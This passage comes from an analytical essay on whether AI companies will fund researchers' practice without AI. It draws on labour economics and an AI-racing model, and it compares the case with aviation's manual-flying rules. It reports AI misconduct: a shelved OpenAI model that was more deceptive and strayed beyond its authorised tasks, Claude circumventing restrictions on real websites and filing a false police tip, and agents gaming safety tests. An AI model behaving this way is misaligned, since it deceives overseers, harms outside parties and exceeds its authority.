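Becker concluded that workers will invest in general skill themselves, because they collect the return. Two things may weaken that incentive for AI researchers. A new employer can see what a candidate has produced with AI far more easily than whether she would catch a subtle flaw without it, so the market may not reward her for staying in practice. And a researcher who expects AI to do the whole job by 2028 has about a year to earn back what she gave up to practice.

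*The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training* (Acemoglu and Pischke, 1999) models a labour market that is less than perfectly competitive, in which firms do sometimes pay for training. For a firm to have a reason to pay, the gap between what a worker produces and what she earns must widen as her skill grows, which Acemoglu and Pischke call a compressed wage structure. A cost of changing jobs that is the same at every skill level doesn't have this effect. If leaving costs a researcher $200,000 however skilled she is, her employer can pay her $200,000 less than she produces whether or not she practises.

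Suppose practice raises a researcher's output by $100,000 but raises the pay she could get elsewhere by only $60,000. That leaves $40,000 for her and the company to divide. If they have equal bargaining power and there is a 20% chance that her employment ends before the gain arrives, the company can expect to gain $16,000, so it would spend at most that much on a skill worth $100,000. If the chance rises to 50%, the limit drops to $10,000.

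Poaching weakens investment in skill. *Training and Innovation in an Imperfect Labour Market* (Acemoglu, 1997) shows that when the labour market has frictions, future employers capture part of the gain from general training, so firms and workers together invest too little. In AI research, the future employer is likely to be a direct competitor. A company that keeps a researcher in practice may lose research time, fall behind a rival, and later lose the researcher to that rival.

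Firms do pay for general skills. Acemoglu and Pischke cite estimates that a large German firm spends over DM 7,500 a year, net, on each apprentice, even though outside boards examine the apprentices and many of their skills are useful elsewhere. Temporary-work agencies in the United States have taught new staff typing and computer skills at their own expense. AI is a faster market than these, and its departing employees are more likely to take a research lead with them.

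Some of the frictions that Acemoglu and Pischke describe exist at AI companies. An employer that watches a researcher work learns whether she can still debug by hand, while a rival has to guess. Rivals' difficulty in judging her skill, which discourages her from paying for practice herself, could therefore encourage her employer to pay for it, provided the employer checks how skilled she is. General skill is also worth more when combined with knowledge of a particular company's systems. Tracing a fault through a proprietary codebase maintains both, and only some of that skill and knowledge is useful to a competitor.

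Other frictions on their list, such as minimum wages and union pay scales, have little to do with AI researchers. But large differences in pay don't rule out compression. Booth and Zoega point out in *Is wage compression a necessary condition for firm-financed general training?* that Acemoglu and Pischke's condition concerns the absolute gap between output and pay. If every worker's output and pay doubled, that gap would widen while the ratio stayed the same. A company could therefore pay its best researchers far more than the rest and still keep a larger amount of the value they produce.

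### Keeping staff by keeping them skilled

Poaching can also work in favour of practice. If researchers care about staying good at their work, a company that lets their skills fade may lose them, and one that protects those skills may attract them. Singh and colleagues build this possibility into their model, in which a company decides how much to involve a worker in tasks that an AI can usually do better. Three of their terms need defining:

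- Engagement is how much of the work the company routes through the worker instead of leaving it to the AI.
- Capability is how good the AI's output is when it works.
- Reliability is how often it works.

The first version of the model has one company and two periods. The company's only reason to engage a worker is to have someone who can cope if the AI fails later (the fallback motive). It directs most of this effort to the least skilled workers, who have the most to learn and whose wages rise least as they improve.

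A company has less reason to keep workers in practice as a fallback when AI becomes more reliable. In one of the paper's examples, where AI fails 45% of the time in the first period, the company would keep nobody engaged if it expected the later failure rate to be below about 10%. Greater AI capability doesn't affect this motive, because the worker's skill matters only when the AI isn't working.

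Reliability also makes skill harder to keep. In the model, people learn by working with the AI and by taking over when it fails, so rarer failures mean less practice. The engagement that holds skill steady is

erosion rate / (erosion rate + learning rate × chance of failure).

With the values in the same example, that is 57% when AI fails 45% of the time and 92% when it fails 5% of the time. Unaided practice could weaken this link, because a company can switch the AI off instead of waiting for it to fail.

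The second version has two identical companies and workers who can move between them. Both pay the going wage for a given level of skill, so a worker compares how each job will affect her skill and therefore her later pay. To attract her, a company may now involve her in the work even in the last period, when it has no future failures to prepare for. It has more reason to do this for workers closest to the AI's level, because involving them reduces output less and extra skill adds more to their future pay.

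Competition for staff can thus reverse the pattern, shifting engagement from the least skilled workers to the most skilled of those the AI still outperforms. At an AI company, senior researchers might get the interesting unaided work while juniors supervise agents. That would help the company retain staff this year but wouldn't increase the supply of reviewers in five years.

When workers are mobile, a more capable AI increases engagement, because in this model people learn more from an AI that is further ahead of them. A more reliable AI can raise or lower engagement. If the AI almost never fails, workers get little practice at taking over, so engagement builds little skill and attracts few people. If it fails constantly, workers have little good output to learn from and the company earns too little to pay for the effort. In the paper's example, engagement peaks when the AI fails about half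 the time. The peak weakens or disappears if people can learn only by working with the AI or only by taking over from it.

Companies are probably well past that peak on routine coding, so each further gain in reliability reduces their reason to keep people involved. They may be closer to it on longer tasks, where people still often step in, according to OpenAI's figures.

Whether competition for staff increases practice overall depends on how strongly workers respond to what a job does for their skills. Singh and colleagues prove that if the response is weak, competing companies engage workers no more than a single employer would, and usually less, as Becker's argument implies. Identical companies can also make different choices. In one example, a company that engages its workers fully earns 7.465 per worker, while its rival engages nobody, hires from the same pool later and earns 7.732.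 The example assumes that AI fails 72% of the time at first, so it shows that such free-riding is possible but gives little evidence of how likely it is.

Like the employers in the model, AI companies are few and compete for people with portable skills. The model's assumption of equal pay is less realistic, since AI companies can outbid one another, but the results held in a numerical version where companies also offered bonuses. A bigger problem is that everyone in the model can see when the AI has failed, whereas in AI research the most damaging failures may be ones that nobody notices. Skill would then be valuable even while the AI appeared to be working, so practice would be more valuable than it is in the model, but also harder for a manager to justify.

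The retention argument assumes that researchers choose employers partly for the chance to stay in practice. Anthropic's staff have said they worry about losing their skills, but that doesn't show they would turn down a job over it. Many researchers may prefer the company with the best agents and the most computing power, and see an afternoon without either as a drawback. If employers come to reward people for directing agents well, ambitious staff will want to practice that instead. Researchers who think full automation is close also have little reason to care what their debugging skills will be worth in 2030.

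### Racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race with a finish line, which the models so far lack. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The "enmity" e is 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins, and 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

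The teams end up at a Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own level of safety. Suppose the teams all know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the runner-up, where e is enmity. Overtaking isn't worth the risk as long as s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or equivalently s ≤ Δ/e. The leader's safety is therefore its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so two evenly matched teams take no precautions.

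The table gives the chance of disaster that the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues produce when μ is 2, so that differences in capability can count for up to twice as much as precautions:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
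| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The danger increases with more teams, more enmity between them and, to the surprise of Armstrong and colleagues, more knowledge of each other's capabilities. A team that can see a rival just behind it knows that a small cut in safety might decide the race, whereas a team that knows nothing has to weigh that cut against all the cases in which it would have won anyway. One exception is that adding teams lowers the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than precautions. Only weak teams cut safety in that case, and the winner is seldom weak when there are many teams.

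Practice resembles the precautions in this model because it slows progress and reduces the chance of disaster, but it removes much less danger. In the model, a team that drops all precautions is certain to cause a disaster, which makes a runner-up hesitate to do so. In the earlier worked example, practice prevented a catastrophe in one year out of 500. A company in second place would give up practice for almost any real chance of coming first, even if it were fairly friendly towards the leader.

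The leader can then lose only as many days to practice as it is ahead of its nearest rival in research progress. Suppose a practice programme delays research by 14 days, and five companies' positions are scattered at random over a range of 140 days. The leader would be 23 days ahead on average, enough to cover the programme. But because the lead varies, the leader would still skip about a fifth of the practice on average. A leader only five days ahead would skip nearly two-thirds. The companies behind would have no reason to practise while they still had a chance of catching up.

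There are few frontier AI companies, and they publish enough benchmark scores to know roughly how they compare. That puts them closer to the right-hand column of the table, although they can't see one another's unreleased models. The winner-takes-all ending fits less well, because a company that releases a model two weeks late loses only some of its customers and can try again with the next model. The more the market works this way, the weaker the pressure to drop practice. The pressure would be strongest if companies believed that the first to fully automate research would gain a permanent lead.

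The model also treats every day spent on safety as a day lost, whereas practice may recover some of the time it takes. Even a company that cares about safety could drop practice in good conscience if it considers its rivals reckless, because it then has a reason to stay ahead of them.

The race adds a problem beyond the gap between private and social losses. Each team in the model counts a disaster as the worst possible result for itself, and the teams still cut safety. Making a company pay for all the harm it causes would help, but it wouldn't remove the advantage of cutting safety before a rival does.

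### When a company would pay

A secure lead most directly helps a company make time for practice, but at most one company can have such a lead at a time. The lead must be longer than the delay practice causes, so more companies can accept practice with shorter delays. A company that could never spare 14 days a year could still spare three, the middle-case delay from a 2% practice share. Some practice takes so little time that employers already require it. Shell, for example, has its early-career employees frame a problem before they turn to AI, according to Singh and colleagues.

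Scarce staff who value their skills can also persuade a company to pay for practice, but only if they ask for it when choosing between jobs. Otherwise their scarcity mostly makes them easier to poach. Managers also need to expect that they will still be there, and will answer for the results, when the skills run short. Leaders who expect the race to end in 2028 aren't planning that far ahead, however sincerely they worry about oversight.

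Companies are most likely to pay for practice when a failure would hurt them and the skill is hard to take to another employer. For example, a company might well have its on-call team rehearse restoring its training cluster without agents, even if nobody required it. The company loses money every hour the cluster is down, only a few people have to practise, and much of what they know is useless to a rival.

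A company racing its rivals would first drop the practice that keeps a researcher able to notice when an agent has gamed a safety test. Rivals would value that skill as much as her employer does, if they could see it, and most of the harm from a missed error might fall on outsiders. With a competitor a week behind and a release due next month, her manager would probably ask her to clear the review queue instead of practicing.

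## What do AI companies do and promise now?

Some engineers at Anthropic make time to work without AI, but they seem to do it on their own initiative. The evidence comes from the company's December 2025 study of its own staff, *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*.

### Anthropic's study of its staff

In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. It also analysed 200,000 Claude Code transcripts from February and August of that year. On average, respondents used Claude in 59% of their work and thought it made them 50% more productive. They recalled figures of 28% and 20% for a year earlier. More than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work.

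Debugging was the most common daily use, with 55% of those surveyed using Claude for it every day, while 42% had Claude explain existing code daily. Shen and Tamkin count debugging and reading code among the skills that help people oversee AI-written code, so staff were giving up some of the practice they most needed for that oversight.

In the transcripts, people intervened less over those six months. The longest run of actions that Claude Code took without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2 on average, while the number of human turns per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Interviewees said they kept high-level design for themselves, but many called that boundary a "moving target", and design and planning grew from 1% to 10% of Claude Code use. One engineer compared the change to using Google Maps only for unfamiliar routes at first, then eventually using it for the daily commute without questioning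 the directions.

Several interviewees worried about losing what they used to learn incidentally. Someone who debugs a hard problem by hand reads a lot of code and documentation that doesn't help solve it, but learns more about how the system works. One engineer said this happens much less now because Claude goes straight to the problem. Another worried less about being able to code alone than about being able to supervise AI safely. As an example of what supervision can require, a security engineer said Claude had proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", which only someone with experience would have recognised as a problem.

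Some engineers deliberately work without Claude to stay in practice. One said that every once in a while they don't ask Claude to solve a problem, even when they know it could: "It helps me keep myself sharp." Anthropic doesn't report how many people do this or how often. "Every once in a while" could easily mean an hour a month, and such a habit is easy to drop in a busy week.

Other engineers saw little need to stay in practice. One thought testing ideas faster with AI had sped up their learning in some areas. Another admitted their skills were "for sure atrophying" but expected them to come back if needed. A third objected to the idea of getting rusty because it assumes that coding will one day go back to how it was before AI.

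The Norwegian colonoscopy results partly support the second engineer, but the skill would return only after someone noticed it was needed. The third engineer's objection is stronger for writing code than for checking it.

We can't tell from the study how common any of these views are. About half the respondents answered posts on internal Slack channels. The rest answered direct messages, which went to 207 people and had a 31% response rate. Anthropic interviewed the first 53 people who responded. Answers weren't anonymous, which may have made people more willing to praise Claude and less willing to admit that they could no longer do part of their job. The best models at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, and staff have delegated far more since.

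### The follow-up promised for 2026

At the end of the study, Anthropic wrote that it was discussing the findings with staff and leadership, including how to support professional development and what counts as good practice in AI-assisted work. It expected to "share more concrete plans in 2026".

Some follow-up has appeared, mostly about jobs and careers. In June, Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) favoured retraining and redeploying people as their roles change, and redesigning early-career roles around AI. It also described Anthropic's services for business customers, such as training and tools to measure their workforce's fluency with AI, though a person can become very fluent with AI while losing the ability to work without it.

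In October Anthropic published the employment study by Wilmers and colleagues. According to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, the study discusses these measures for employers: broad share ownership, an early-warning system for jobs that AI is changing, and help for staff who need to change roles within the company. These could soften the effects of automation on employees, but none of them sets aside time for researchers to work without Claude, such as an afternoon a week.

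The same study may have made the problem look less urgent to managers. It compared code that people wrote by hand with code that the same people produced with agents, in the same month and the same part of the codebase. The agents' code was no more likely to be deleted or reverted within 90 days. That is good news about the code, but the measure misses flaws that nobody finds, and a researcher's misreading of an experiment may never lead to a revert.

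Individual employees have been more direct about losing skills. Addy Osmani, an engineer who works on Claude Code and previously spent more than 14 years at Google, wrote in November that "nothing in my day-to-day forces critical thinking on me". According to TechRadar's *'Skills you stop exercising are going to go away'*, he expects unused skills to disappear "probably faster than you might guess". He still strongly supports using agents and often runs several at once.

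Osmani describes a gradual slide in which a person first gives tasks to AI while still taking responsibility for the result, then builds on its output without checking it, and finally adopts its conclusions as their own. Osmani calls this last stage "cognitive surrender", a term from the Wharton researchers Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave. Someone might read an agent's first report carefully, skim the second and look only at the outline of the third, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 recounts in *Anthropic工程师警告：AI越强，人类越容易陷入“认知投降”* (2026).

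The amount of output makes some skimming unavoidable. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) cites an estimate from the October study that an employee in engineering or research would need 424 hours to read what their agents produce in one week, which has only 168 hours. Practice would help the employee decide which parts to read closely, but it would also leave less time for reading.

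Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Skill Decay*, had already argued in August that practice now has to be deliberate, because using agents skips the work that used to provide it. He suggests that newcomers guess an answer before prompting an agent, predict what might fail, and occasionally work through a problem by hand. The first two take minutes, so they would barely slow research. But he also mentions the pressure to ship quickly and move on, which his advice leaves each engineer to resist alone.

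Kristen Swanson, who leads research on AI fluency at Anthropic, gives a different reason to work without AI. When someone already does a task well, checking and correcting the AI's version can take longer than doing it themselves. Most of her job is telling people when to do the work themselves, according to The News International's *Anthropic's AI expert spends half her time saying no* (2026). This kind of practice doesn't slow the company's work, but there will be less of it as models improve, because fewer tasks will be quicker to do by hand.

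### What companies reward

If an employer counts how much its staff use AI, practising without it looks like slacking. *Software Engineers Say They're Losing the Ability to Code*, an article by Vermes for the technology site Futurism, reports that Meta and other companies introduced "leaderboards" showing which employees were using the most AI tokens, the small pieces of text that companies count to measure AI use. An engineer who practised without AI for half a day a week would fall about a tenth behind an equally busy colleague on such a board, unless she left AI agents running while she practised.

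A leaderboard can change what people do even if it doesn't affect their pay, because it shows them what their managers are watching. It also rewards having an agent write everything, which uses more tokens than asking it one conceptual question and was associated with low quiz scores in Shen and Tamkin's trial.

Vermes also cites engineers who told the news site 404 Media that they were losing skills. One had forgotten how to implement a routine programming interface after years in the job. Another said his employer hadn't forced him to use AI, but he and his colleagues were given a coding tool and found themselves using it regularly. A few anonymous accounts can't show how widespread the problem is, but the second suggests that removing leaderboards wouldn't by itself get engineers practicing again.

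Anthropic's hiring has moved in the same direction, though less crudely. The October study used an automated classifier to analyze interviewers' score cards for people hired since 2024. The share of technical assessments that mentioned skill with AI tools rose from about 5% to about 15%, 华尔街见闻 reports. For non-technical jobs it rose from about 7% to about 28%.

Interviewers also paid more attention to judgement and autonomy, so the company evidently values some of what practice protects. But hiring people with good judgement doesn't maintain that judgement, and they developed it elsewhere, probably by doing the sort of work that agents now do.

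The supply of such people depends on someone hiring beginners. The junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026. About a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software-engineering managers said AI had led them to hire fewer people, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. Hochstein points out that if the whole industry stops hiring junior engineers, it will eventually run out of senior ones. But hiring experienced people still makes sense for any one company as long as there are enough of them.

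### Time set aside for work without AI

The clearest examples of employers scheduling work without AI come from other industries. In the survey that Singh and colleagues cite, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) asked 70 senior executives about "de-skilling". Almost 90% had seen staff rely on AI output without challenging it, and 53% said junior employees were developing more slowly. Yet only one in ten companies had an organisation-wide strategy or targeted initiatives to address the problem, and a third had never explicitly discussed it.

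The sample is small, and BCG sells advice on problems like this one. Still, half of the leaders already see skill loss while only a tenth work at companies that are acting on it, which is roughly the gap that the economic models of impatient employers would predict.

BCG also describes a few companies that are setting aside time for work without AI. A large Indian bank holds an AI-free session on the first Friday of every month, with case studies, design exercises and team retrospectives. A US telecommunications company is introducing a yearly hackathon in which teams have three days to build a working prototype without AI.

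Three days a year is a practice share of about 1.3%. In the middle case worked out earlier, a frontier AI company would lose roughly two days of research progress a year, which it could probably accept even in a close race. But the practice may not do much good, because the Polish doctors' detection rate was already lower in the first three months after AI arrived, and an annual event leaves much longer gaps than that.

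The content of practice matters as well as the hours. Building a prototype exercises design and coding, while the bank's sessions seem closer to general problem-solving. Neither does much to train people to catch an agent cheating on a test. Some organisations in BCG's account come closer by putting made-up facts and other AI errors into training exercises to see whether employees notice. An AI company could similarly plant faults in real experiments.

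Managers at CNIL, France's data protection authority, assess how employees use AI and how well they challenge its output. This is nearly the opposite of a token leaderboard, which ranks employees by how much AI they use. BCG recommends six measures and says that building human skill into performance reviews is the hardest and least used of them. One reason is that AI makes everyone's finished work look similar, so managers have to find out how each employee produced it.

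None of the organisations in these examples is racing to build frontier AI. A bank that spends a Friday on case studies is unlikely to lose its place in the market, and its rivals can't use the extra day to build a better version of the tool that everyone depends on.

### What the safety frameworks cover

The leading AI companies make their most formal promises in safety frameworks. These documents name capabilities that could make a model dangerous and set out what the company will do when a model reaches them. The versions that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2025 all covered AI research automation:

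- OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) set its "High" threshold at a model that helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. At the "Critical" threshold, which includes full automation of AI research, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.
- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in its May 2025 version, had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have to make a case that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend.
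- Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) had one threshold for models that substantially accelerate AI progress, and another for models that could automate the work of any team at Google focused on improving AI.

All three relied on their own staff to review test results, decide whether a model had crossed a threshold and judge whether the safeguards were good enough. As AI does more of the testing and analysis, staff increasingly have to decide whether to trust its work.

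But none of the 2025 versions committed a company to keeping its reviewers or researchers in practice. Anthropic's came closest. It promised to run exercises to prepare for certain incidents, with examples that included pausing training and responding to a security breach involving a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Such an exercise tests whether people know whom to call and what to switch off. Staff could pass it with an agent's help, and it would not maintain or improve their ability to find a flaw in an experiment.

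Companies revise these frameworks as models improve, so the 2025 texts are poor evidence of what a company promises at the end of 2026. They do show that when AI research automation first became a formal concern, companies set thresholds for what models could do but not for what staff could still do without the models.

### Two delays for safety

AI companies do sometimes give up time for safety. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

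Anthropic made a different kind of trade-off the following month, when it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic suspended access even though it called the impact minimal.

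OpenAI's decision is the stronger evidence, because the company gave up a planned release while competitors were free to launch their own models. But the delay was fairly short, since a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026). OpenAI also lost sales and perhaps some prestige, but its researchers could keep working on the next model at full speed, which they couldn't do if they had to set aside time for practice.

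Anthropic's suspension probably made its evaluations less realistic or harder to set up. But it applied to evaluations, so it didn't necessarily slow the agents that write the company's code. Neither company had to slow down its researchers, as keeping them in practice would.

Each company also faced a specific problem. OpenAI had a model that had failed its tests, and releasing it could have hurt customers and the company. Anthropic had a list of incidents and some unhappy outsiders. In one incident, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". An executive who proposes keeping researchers in practice has no such failure or complaint to point to. If practice works, the error it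 was meant to catch does no damage, and few people outside the company hear about it.

A one-off delay also needs only one decision, usually by senior people who can explain it to staff and investors, whereas a practice programme needs a decision every week. On the figures in the earlier worked example, with 46 half-day sessions a year, each session sets research back about seven hours and has a 1 in 23,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. A manager with a Friday deadline can cancel a session without feeling reckless, and she will have an equally good reason to cancel the next one.

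Outsiders can also see when a company delays a model. Customers and regulators heard that OpenAI had shelved one, and the company may have gained some trust as a result. A company that gives its researchers half a day a week to practise gets no such credit unless it publicises the programme. It then has to persuade people that researchers really get that time, and its rivals learn how much research time it is giving up.

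Companies do accept some ongoing delays for safety. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says that its stricter requirements are slowing releases, and it presumably expects to apply them to more than one model. But these requirements are tied to a release, which gives somebody a reason to ask whether the tests were done. When a researcher skips an afternoon of debugging by hand, no similar event prompts anyone to check, and her output that week will look slightly better.

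## What has aviation's guidance on manual flying achieved?

US airlines have less freedom than AI companies to skip practice. They must not let a pilot fly passengers unless she has recently made a few take-offs and landings, kept up with her proficiency checks and practised certain manoeuvres by hand in a simulator. The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), also advises airlines to have pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights, but airlines can ignore this advice. Of these measures, the advice most resembles unaided practice at an AI company, and there is very little evidence that it has made pilots fly by hand more.

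### What the rules require

The recency requirement is the simplest. *Pilot qualification*, in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of federal regulations), requires a pilot to have made three take-offs and landings within the past 90 days, in the same type of aircraft or an approved simulator. A pilot who has not done this must make three more while a check pilot watches, including a take-off with a simulated engine failure and an instrument approach down to the lowest height the airline is authorised to use. The check pilot then certifies that the pilot is proficient or asks for more manoeuvres.

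Most pilots meet this requirement in their normal work. Three landings a quarter is about twelve a year, and a short-haul pilot can make twelve in a week or two. The rule matters more for relief pilots on long international flights, who may go months without landing an aircraft. Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* describes landing practice in the simulator as a routine chore for these pilots, and many domestic pilots had to do it too during the pandemic. The rule counts landings rather than time spent flying by hand, so a pilot can satisfy it even if the autopilot does nearly all the flying between landings.

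A captain must also have passed a proficiency check in the same type of aircraft within the past 12 months, and have completed either another check or an approved simulator course within the past six months, according to LegalFix's *Proficiency checks*.

A newer training rule deals directly with manual flying. The eCFR's *Pilots* lists what every airline pilot must practise in a high-grade simulator. Pilots must fly by hand at very low speed, with unreliable airspeed readings, and through a departure and an arrival on instruments. They must also recover from a full stall and from an upset, an unsafe condition that could end in loss of control. They repeat all this every 24 months and practise recovering from a bounced landing every 36 months.

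A 2009 crash helped bring about the training rule. A regional airliner approaching Buffalo, New York, slowed until a safety device began shaking the captain's controls. He was startled and pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. All 49 people on board and one on the ground died. *Government not ensuring airline pilots' skills are sharp* (Lowy, 2016) recounts the crash. The FAA published the rule four years later in the Federal Register as *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013). Its background included an act of Congress and recommendations from accident investigators. Airlines had until March 2019 to comply, ten years after the crash.

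### The advice to fly by hand

The FAA restricts the autopilot in the first few hundred feet after take-off, but these rules don't otherwise make anyone fly by hand with passengers aboard. In January 2013 the agency tried to encourage manual flying with a one-page safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*. Its analysts had found an increase in manual handling errors, and the agency warned that continuous use of the autopilot could leave pilots slower to recover an aircraft in trouble. It asked airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand, for example when workload was low.

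A committee of regulators and industry representatives wanted firmer guidance. In 2016 it unanimously adopted the Air Carrier Training Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Recommendation 16-10*, under which each airline would have a policy of expecting pilots to take opportunities to fly by hand. The committee did not insist that the policy list when pilots should do so.

The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) replaced the brief suggestions of 2013 with more specific ones, and the agency carried most of them over into a longer document in November 2022, the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022). Its chapter on manual flight advises an airline to adopt a policy that would:

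- encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, and potentially entire flights
- let them practise with different combinations of aids switched off, including the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer
- tell captains to weigh the weather, traffic, time of day, fatigue and the crew's experience, then use their own judgement
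- give relief pilots regular time at the controls
- explain how pilots regain proficiency after an absence
- avoid blanket rules, such as a ban on hand-flying at night.

The policy should also avoid quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them. This is reasonable because nobody knew how many hours would keep a pilot proficient, and a captain short of her quota at the end of the month might hand-fly in weather that called for the autopilot. But without a quota, inspectors have no required number of hours to check.

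An inspector could not enforce the circular either. In it, the FAA notes that its contents "do not have the force and effect of law" and offers them as one acceptable way to meet its training requirements. The FAA's website lists the circular as active.

### What the auditors found

In *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation* (2016), the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, examined what had happened since the first alert. Its auditors picked nine of 81 airlines at random and interviewed managers at all nine, pilots at eight, and the FAA teams responsible for overseeing those airlines. They also read 19 simulator training plans. The audit ran from March 2014 to November 2015, so the airlines had had at least a year to act on the alert.

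Two of the nine airlines discouraged their pilots from flying by hand under normal conditions. One of them told pilots to use the highest level of automation and to hand-fly only in "low-threat" environments. This wording resembled the FAA's advice, but senior managers told the auditors that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments. An airline could therefore adopt the recommended wording and still give its pilots almost no practice.

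Nine airlines is a small sample, so if two of them discouraged hand-flying, the share among all 81 could plausibly have been between about 5% and about 50%.

The auditors could say even less about how much manual flying took place. Only two of the nine airlines analysed their data to see how often pilots used the autopilot. Senior FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation for 90% of flight time, but had no industry-wide analysis to support this. The FAA had not determined whether manual flying had increased since its alert, and its inspectors had no guidance on how to judge whether pilots were doing enough of it.

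Even the binding requirements left room to avoid practising manual flying. Pilots had to be proficient in take-offs, landings and abnormal events, but could use varying levels of automation. One pilot who evaluated candidates for the FAA said most "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" to reduce the chance of a mistake while being graded. None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how much time pilots had to spend flying manually.

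Meanwhile, the FAA was reducing pilots' opportunities to fly manually. It had introduced more than 1,550 flight procedures that rely on advanced automation, many of which let aircraft follow more precise paths and so make better use of crowded airspace. Airlines that kept the autopilot on were partly responding to these procedures. The auditors expected opportunities for manual flying to shrink further.

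In the audit, the Inspector General recommended guidance with measures that airlines could use to train and evaluate pilot monitoring, which means watching the flight path, the automation and the other pilot's actions. The FAA agreed to define monitoring duties but rejected measures as the basis for training. The second recommendation was for standards to determine whether pilots got enough opportunity in training to develop, maintain and demonstrate manual skills. The FAA agreed and pointed to its 2013 training rule. The Inspector General left both recommendations open because the FAA had offered no measures for monitoring and hadn't explained how it knew the new training would be enough.

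### What has changed since the audit

By March 2019, the Inspector General's office sounded more satisfied. In *Perspectives on Overseeing the Safety of the U.S. Air Transportation System*, Scovel (2019) told a Senate subcommittee that the FAA had taken steps to emphasise manual flying and monitoring skills, as his office had recommended. The training rule had just become binding on every US airline. But Scovel still relied on the 2016 audit's 90% estimate for the use of automation. His evidence of improvement was about what airlines had to teach, and he gave no figures on how much their pilots flew by hand.

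The 2022 circular suggests that habits had not changed greatly. Almost ten years after the first alert, the FAA wrote that pilots on average fly by hand for only a small part of a flight, usually just take-off and landing. Manual flying could still have increased from an even smaller share. Showing that the advice had worked would require figures from before and after 2013, and the audit found that most of the airlines it visited weren't analysing them.

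The circular recommends that airlines check their policies against data from training, flight recordings and pilot surveys. It also recommends testing pilots in situations they don't expect, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without the flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from air traffic control. Airlines may decline to do either, but one that did both would know far more about its pilots than the airlines in the audit did.

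More recent advice could discourage some hand-flying. In 2025 the FAA issued an alert about the dangers of visual approaches, in which pilots line up with the runway by sight. Flying's *FAA Issues Alert on Visual Approach Risks* reports that the agency advised crews to consider asking for an instrument approach instead. Pilots can fly instrument approaches by hand too, but visual approaches are a natural time to practice, and a cautious airline may well decide that its pilots should fly fewer of them.

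Europe's aviation safety agency, EASA, issued an information bulletin called *Manual Flight Training and Operations* in 2013, the same year as the FAA's first alert. Airlines don't have to follow the recommendations in such bulletins. In 2022, requirements on the use of cockpit automation still varied from country to country.

### Which flying skills fade

Some parts of manual flying seem to last much longer without practice than others, though the advice treats it as one skill. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports on 16 airline pilots who flew routine and non-routine scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The researchers varied how much automation the pilots used, graded their flying and asked them what they were thinking about. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well, even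 if they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument system had failed.

In an interview with Inside Science, Casner compared hand-eye skills to tying shoes or riding a bike. He said people tend to keep these skills once they learn them well, whereas cognitive skills require a person to stop and think about the situation. Automation may also make it easier for pilots' attention to drift from the flight. Designers meant it to free pilots to plan ahead, but in a companion study from the same simulator sessions, described by the Flight Safety Foundation, pilots' minds sometimes wandered during uneventful periods.

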